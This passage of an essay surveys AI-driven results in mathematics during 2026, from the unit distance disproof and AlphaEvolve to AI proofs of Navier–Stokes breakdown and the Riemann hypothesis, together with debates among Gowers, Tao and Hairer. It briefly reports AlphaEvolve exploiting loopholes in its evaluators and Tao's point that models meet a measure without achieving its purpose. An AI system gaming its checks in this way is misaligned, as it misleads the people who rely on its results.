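pairs for a constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so this is only slightly faster than linear growth. Erdős believed that nobody could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The disproof gives an infinite family of counterexamples. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements of n points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

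The family generalizes the grid, whose points can be treated as complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so the aim is to find a number system with a great many such differences. Erdős got more of them by using more primes in a single number system, while the model used a fixed set of primes and an endless sequence of ever larger number systems. The points of each system form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the construction projects those in a bounded region onto the plane. Algebraic number theorists already knew that suitable sequences exist but had not expected them to matter for distances between points in the plane.

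Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, wrote a simplified proof with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI released it together with the result and quoted Gowers's word "milestone" in the announcement. The comments call for some care because OpenAI chose whom to approach, but they are not advertising. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that the paper leaves out the occasions on which AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and that the model had not cited closely related earlier work.

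Gowers first heard the news on a Zoom call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, which came "as a big relief". He had assumed that a proof would need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample after trying lots of things. He did not say that the model had found its counterexample this way.

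Gowers then tried to make the difference precise, using a measure his Cambridge group had been discussing. Experts are given hints until they can reconstruct a proof, and the hints are written as a string of k bits. An expert without hints could try all $2^k$ strings, so the difficulty is something like $2^k + t$, where t is the time it takes to finish the proof given the right hints. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, though it should count for more when it is surprising, and Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove this conjecture. A later hint, which Sawin suggested to him, was to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that the whole list of hints is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would need a much longer one. He called this wild speculation, and he lacked the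 number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

Alon and colleagues disagreed about how much the result shows. Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. This fits the short list of hints, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group until the model had produced its proof. Arul Shankar took the proof as evidence that models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample and given up, warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

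Gowers had by now reversed his forecast. He bet that progress was not about to reach a plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. Even if progress did stop, he thought people would probably find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems. In a footnote he also guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. He gave no year in which machines would surpass people, but in his blog post of 8 May he guessed that by 2029, when a student starting that autumn might finish a PhD, research in mathematics would have changed "out of all recognition".

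### Tao tries 67 problems

While Gowers was testing what a model could do alone with one problem, Tao had been more interested in what it could do with many. From January 2025, he and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked with two Google DeepMind mathematicians on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes programs that search for mathematical objects. A separate program, the evaluator, scores what each search finds. The model then rewrites the better programs, and the cycle repeats. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one slow call to the language model can start a search that covers millions of candidates with little computation.

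The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly about making some number as large or as small as possible. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the remaining eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right field could have got any of these results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where none of them was an expert.

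Human advice still made a large difference. One problem asks for the smallest set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. On a plane of q × q points, with q a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out about q log q points. The team then told it that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without saying how. It soon found sets that came close and eventually some that matched. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system is good at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but have been missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

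In February 2026 Tao judged that progress was slightly ahead of his 2023 forecast of a trustworthy AI co-author, and in March he said AI was ready for regular use. He expected mathematicians to study thousands of problems at once and collect statistics on them. But he also told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The AlphaEvolve paper is one of the few sources that also include the failures.

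His larger argument was that AI makes ideas easy to produce, so checking them becomes what limits progress, and automation is useful only as far as the checking is strict. The AlphaEvolve work has examples of this. If a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere and the evaluator tests it only at selected points, the search may return a function that is positive at those points but not everywhere between them. The team ran into loopholes of this kind and had to design better evaluators.

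They had similar trouble with proofs. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second Google system proved a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the first two steps worked again, but the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians had to check everything by hand.

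### Too many proofs

Tao gave a public lecture in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia and published it in August as an essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and spends most of the essay on what could then go wrong.

Mathematicians have always had several goals, including solving problems, understanding the world and training successors. Progress on one usually brought progress on the others, because somebody who solved a hard problem tended to find a technique, teach it to students and write it up. So the profession could reward solved problems and mostly achieve its other goals too. Tao thinks AI will break this link. A model optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what it stands for, and AI companies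 have a financial interest in results they can count and advertise.

After somebody finds a proof, somebody has to verify it, explain it clearly and persuade other mathematicians to absorb it. Eventually the result goes into the textbooks, usually with a better proof than the first one. Tao calls this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and adds that the models depend on it, since they learned from its output. Institutions such as journals and prizes developed under "proof scarcity", when finding the proof was the hard part. Under "proof abundance", proofs will pile up at every later stage, as some already have. A website that collects Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. No expert has vouched for a substantial number of them, though many are probably correct. In several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to judge.

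Tao shares the First Proof referees' complaint about lopsided explanations, but he also worries about proofs that are too smooth, so better writing will not necessarily help. Human authors leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma proved with unusual care, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao worked through Jean Bourgain's papers with a good deal of frustration and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

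Tao points to the Leiden Declaration for remedies. It is a set of 23 recommendations from June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, under which authors should disclose the tools they use. Above all, Tao wants to avoid people using AI secretly because they fear criticism. He discloses that AI helped him search the literature, draw diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into a paper. He also wants to restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians, where correct homework is not the point. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that in the lecture he urged mathematicians to set the rules themselves and not leave this to "external actors".

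The declaration reserves credit for humans. Gowers is less sure about this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, lists him as questioning such categorical rules, though he too fears a loss of expertise.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to others. This is stricter than anything he had asked of AI users before. He would count a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even when Lean has accepted it. The unit distance disproof meets this standard because nine mathematicians analyzed and rewrote it. ChatGPT's sumset preprint meets it only because of Rajagopal, since Gowers, who had requested the preprint, could not have given such a talk.

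## The three and the AI proofs of famous problems, August to December 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an unreleased model called Astra. Nobody had made progress on the main question of any of these problems for at least a decade. OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000, though Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that there was no information on how many other problems had cost as much and remained unsolved. Three of the ten problems go back to Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

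One result is the first known group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can reproduce any finite part of its multiplication table with as few errors as one likes, while keeping different elements distinct. Another result concerns colouring the line between each pair of points with one of k colours. With enough points, some triangle must have all its sides in one colour, and the problem is to find the largest number of points for which this can be avoided. Two colours are enough for five points, if the sides of a pentagon are red and its diagonals blue. Repeatedly replacing each point with a smaller pentagon in two new colours gives $5^{k/2}$ points for even k, or about $2.24^k$. Astra's proof shows that the maximum eventually exceeds $c^k$ for every fixed c.

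Gowers (2026) called the ten results "extraordinarily impressive" in his 12 August essay, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He had worked on the colouring problem a long time ago and said he had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. He then asked what the models still could not do.

### Counterexamples and a "nose"

He starts by noting that almost all of the most famous problems that language models had solved were settled by an example or a counterexample. Besides the two above, he lists the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map from n-dimensional space to itself stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

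A proof has to cover every case, while a refutation needs only one object, and whoever is looking for it may guess until something works. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* opens its summary of the essay with this difference. Gowers himself spends much of the essay showing that it is hard to pin down. He compares two famous results, in which ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

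$$\exists N\;\;\forall\,\text{odd } n\ge N\;\;\exists\,\text{primes } p_1,p_2,p_3:\quad p_1+p_2+p_3=n$$

$$\exists c>0\;\;\forall n\;\;\exists\, X,Y \text{ of dimension } n:\quad d(X,Y)\ge cn$$

The top line is Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. The bottom line, which Gluskin proved in 1981, compares two ways of measuring length in n-dimensional space, where d is how much one must be distorted to get the other. It was known that d is never more than n, and for the familiar examples it is only about √n. Gluskin picked two ways of measuring length at random and showed that d is very probably almost as large as the upper limit allows.

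Logically the two statements look the same, yet everyone would call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Gowers thinks this is because the two proofs are difficult for different reasons. Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to a given n. Gluskin could easily find spaces of the right dimension, and all his effort went into getting them far apart.

Mathematicians also look for objects constantly when proving general theorems. For example, someone stuck on a proof by induction looks for a stronger statement that would make the induction work, which is also an existence problem. A special talent for existence problems would therefore help a model with nearly all of mathematics, so it would not explain why the model's theorems were weaker than its examples.

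Gowers also does not accept that all these results are counterexamples. He reserves the word for an object that refutes something people had good reason to believe. OpenAI titled the section on sofic groups "A counterexample to the soficity conjecture", but he would call the new group an example, because he doubts that many experts, or even any, strongly believed that all groups are sofic. The colouring result was also an example for him, since he had weakly expected it, though he thinks quite a lot of people had expected the opposite.

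Gowers's own explanation is that the models know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can try many ideas, most of them not especially novel, until one works. This suits some ways of finding an example, such as running through the standard ones or choosing one at random. Other ways require a sense of whether an approach is making progress. These include leaving the object unspecified at first, as his 2013 program did, trying to prove the opposite and seeing what goes wrong, and repairing a failed guess. Gowers calls this sense a "nose", and it lets a person ignore most of the possibilities in a huge search. He had been trying to write it down as rules since his work with Ganesalingam.

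The evidence for the missing nose is thin, and Gowers says he has no scientific answer. Some of it comes from experts, who are often amazed by an AI proof and then decide that a suitable colleague could have found it with the right small hint. The rest comes from his own sessions with GPT-5.6 Pro. When the model failed to solve a problem, it would report that it had reduced the problem to a much narrower question. This sounded promising at first, but no longer did after it had happened five times. Gowers also gives reasons why the ability might not appear by itself as models grow. Besides his earlier point about what published proofs leave out, he argues that training does little to teach a system to avoid dead ends if it can explore them and still succeed. One could try penalizing dead ends during training.

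Tao's comments on the Jacobian counterexample complicate this picture a little. In July he wrote a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, to help people make sense of it. He noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. To verify it, a reader only has to compute one determinant and check that two different points map to the same place. If brute force would not have found it, something must have narrowed the search. That could have been trying many known constructions, which is the kind of search Gowers has in mind, rather than a nose for promising ideas.

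He thought the models would probably acquire the missing ability, and quite soon. To convince him that they had, a result would have to surprise him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three in a line. That proof far surpassed all earlier bounds with a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians immediately used it in their own work.

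### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

The next famous result, which OpenAI published on 8 September, was again an example. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow under these equations can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The official statement offers four versions, and proving any one is enough. Two say that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. The other two, which OpenAI's proof covers, say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

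People seem to have done little of the work during that run. About 10,000 copies of an internal model worked in parallel for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing some 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), according to *突发！陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合声明* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Lean checked the result. There is also a 166-page manuscript, which is long but manageable for a specialist.

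A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released three proofs of breakdown under a smooth force, for the Euler equations for frictionless fluids and for related systems. He had worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen using a force as their route to Navier–Stokes, that hardly anyone else was working on it, and that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their progress had reached the company.

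According to 机器之心, OpenAI says it started on 1 September because of a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It says that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the unpublished work, and that the proofs differ considerably. It could not rule out that anonymized data from its products had helped improve the model. But according to Live Science's September article *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced it.

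The dispute bears on Hairer's claim that AI creates no new ideas. If Buckmaster is right, the model carried out an extremely hard proof along a route that two people had picked, and that choice may have been the most original part. If OpenAI is right, its model found the route independently, but nobody outside the company can tell from the proof alone which account is correct.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that breakdown also happens with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. Tao described both results in a blog post that month, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The proofs are heavily AI-assisted and have computer-checkable versions, but they also have human authors who can answer readers' questions.

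### The medallists' letter

Tao was already worried about proofs piling up faster than people could absorb them, and the events of September made him more critical of the companies. Months earlier, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett (2026) quotes a blog comment Tao wrote the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, looking back with mixed feelings on "that infamous advertisement". Tao wrote that the situation had become markedly worse and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". If OpenAI's account is accurate, a rumour set off the Navier–Stokes run.

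On 11 September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They worry, as Tao did in his July lecture, that a problem can now be solved without anyone understanding anything new. A hurried announcement leaves no time to isolate the new method or cite earlier work.

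Hairer also signed the joint letter, which refers to "AI-conceived ideas" and states that they would "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians developed them. This is quite different from his remark in Astana in 2025 that AI "does not create new ideas". But 25 people agreed on the letter's wording within a week, so his signature doesn't necessarily mean that he has withdrawn his earlier claim.

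Hairer said little on his own that summer. In *2026国际基础科学大会落幕，顶尖科学家热议AI与基础科学*, a Beijing News report on a science congress in August, 张 (2026) paraphrased him in one sentence as saying that AI will not end mathematics but will change how people do research, greatly speed up some of the work and cause some subfields to shrink. In the same report, another medallist, Caucher Birkar, thinks it is still hard for AI to produce truly new ideas. The headline of CRI's *Martin Hajrer* (2026), from the same month, attributes to Hairer the view that mathematicians deal with problems that cannot be automated. In *Interview mit dem Fields-Medaillengewinner Martin Hairer*, 王 (2026) asked him about Chinese science policy, and AI did not come up.

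Hairer's prediction about shrinking subfields is new, and less comforting than his February phrase "quite 'safe'". He has not revised his view on new ideas or commented on the autumn proofs in any public statement found so far, so there is no basis for saying he has changed his mind.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but objected to the letter's sentence that makes conceptual understanding the primary goal and problem-solving only a tool for reaching it. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession that it had the wrong temperament, and he feared a bitter split. Tao also put the post on his own blog.

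In the same post, Gowers said that the success of language models had removed one of the main motives for his Cambridge group's work on human-style proving. He still thinks understanding how people find proofs is worthwhile for its own sake. He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free early access to some models but has never paid him.

### Yang–Mills and Riemann

On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", asks for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and was still open in late November. A computer checked OpenAI's proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills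 Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the proof relies on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. Much of what a reader can learn from the proof is therefore probably in older papers, if the reader can identify them.

Hairer is the closest of the three to this subject. He has worked with colleagues on rigorously constructing Yang–Mills theory in two and three dimensions, where the infinities are milder, so his opinion of the proof would be worth having. The committee may have had his work in mind, but that is a guess.

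On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. This implies that a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by 38,263. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that it also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. Lean's community certified the proof within a day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November and also passed an outside mathematician's computer checks.

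Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes this and Buzzard's remark, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In November, hardly anyone could learn from the proof, although anyone could be sure the theorem was true.

In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, called the hypothesis "verified" rather than a theorem, because for him something is a theorem only once people can explain it in a lecture. This is close to Tao's rule about giving an expert-level talk. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and want to define a proof as something people can share and that gives them insight, though they admit that human proofs are full of gaps and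 small mistakes.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had answered this kind of objection in September, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argued that what counts as a valid proof has changed before, and that the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. The comparison is limited, because somebody wrote and understood each part of the classification, which was not true of the 17 million lines.

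Sarnak and the two philosophers want to reserve the word "proof" for something that also explains. They are not disputing that the hypothesis is true, and using the word their way would not change what Lean has established.

Tao's best-known comments on the subject came before the Riemann proof, in a Numberphile interview in October. He said that mathematics was moving into "an industrial era" and that there had been "something romantic" about the heroic age of people like Andrew Wiles, who worked alone on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years.

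The Riemann proof is the most important of the later results for Gowers's argument. A breakdown of Navier–Stokes is an example of a flow, and the Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory exists, so both fit the pattern he described in August. But the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every nontrivial zero, and it was proved, so the models' strongest theorems no longer fall short of their strongest counterexamples. His explanation of the pattern may still hold. Ten thousand agents exchanging millions of messages look rather like a system that tries things until it gets lucky, and a proof that starts out at 17 million lines does not suggest ruthless pruning. His cap-set test is whether a proof uses a surprising method that seems natural afterwards, and in November nobody understood the Riemann proof well enough to apply it. No comment by Gowers on the result has been found.

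### Are there new ideas in these proofs?

If a new idea just means a new proof, then Claude had one, because the internet contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for it to learn.

Most of the argument since the spring has been about new combinations of known methods. In August, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted the AI results so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance disproof is both, and Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. When a person finds a combination like that, colleagues call it an idea. Even if a small hint would have been enough, as the experts Gowers describes say, the hard part was finding that hint, which nobody had done in 80 years.

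A new concept is a stricter standard, and Hairer used it in February when he asked for "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". Ricci flow, which Hamilton invented and Perelman used to prove the Poincaré conjecture, is a good example because others could use it on different problems. Nobody seems to have named anything like it in the AI proofs. People also set up nearly everything around those proofs, from the zeta function to Lean's library, and Alpöge steered the Riemann proof for at least part of the way. Sarnak describes a machine that goes further than people when it "sits on our shoulder". On this reading, Hairer can give up his claim about combinations and still keep the one about concepts.

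The case against him is that people who knew all the standard methods and many ingenious ones failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. It would be strange if the right mixture of those methods had been enough all along. Yates compares the proof to Move 37, the move in a 2016 Go match that human experts first took for a mistake and later admired. The shorter version of the proof supports this side a little. It is over 200 times shorter than the original 17 million lines, so most of those lines were not essential, and what is left may have a structure that people can follow.

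I think the unit distance proof makes the flat statement that AI creates no new ideas very hard to defend, and the Riemann proof makes it harder. The claim about concepts is still open, because the Riemann proof could contain a concept that no one has recognized yet. Finding out will take people who can read the proof. By December the number theorist Jack Thorne had given a talk in Cambridge that "nearly burst the lecture theatre", according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).
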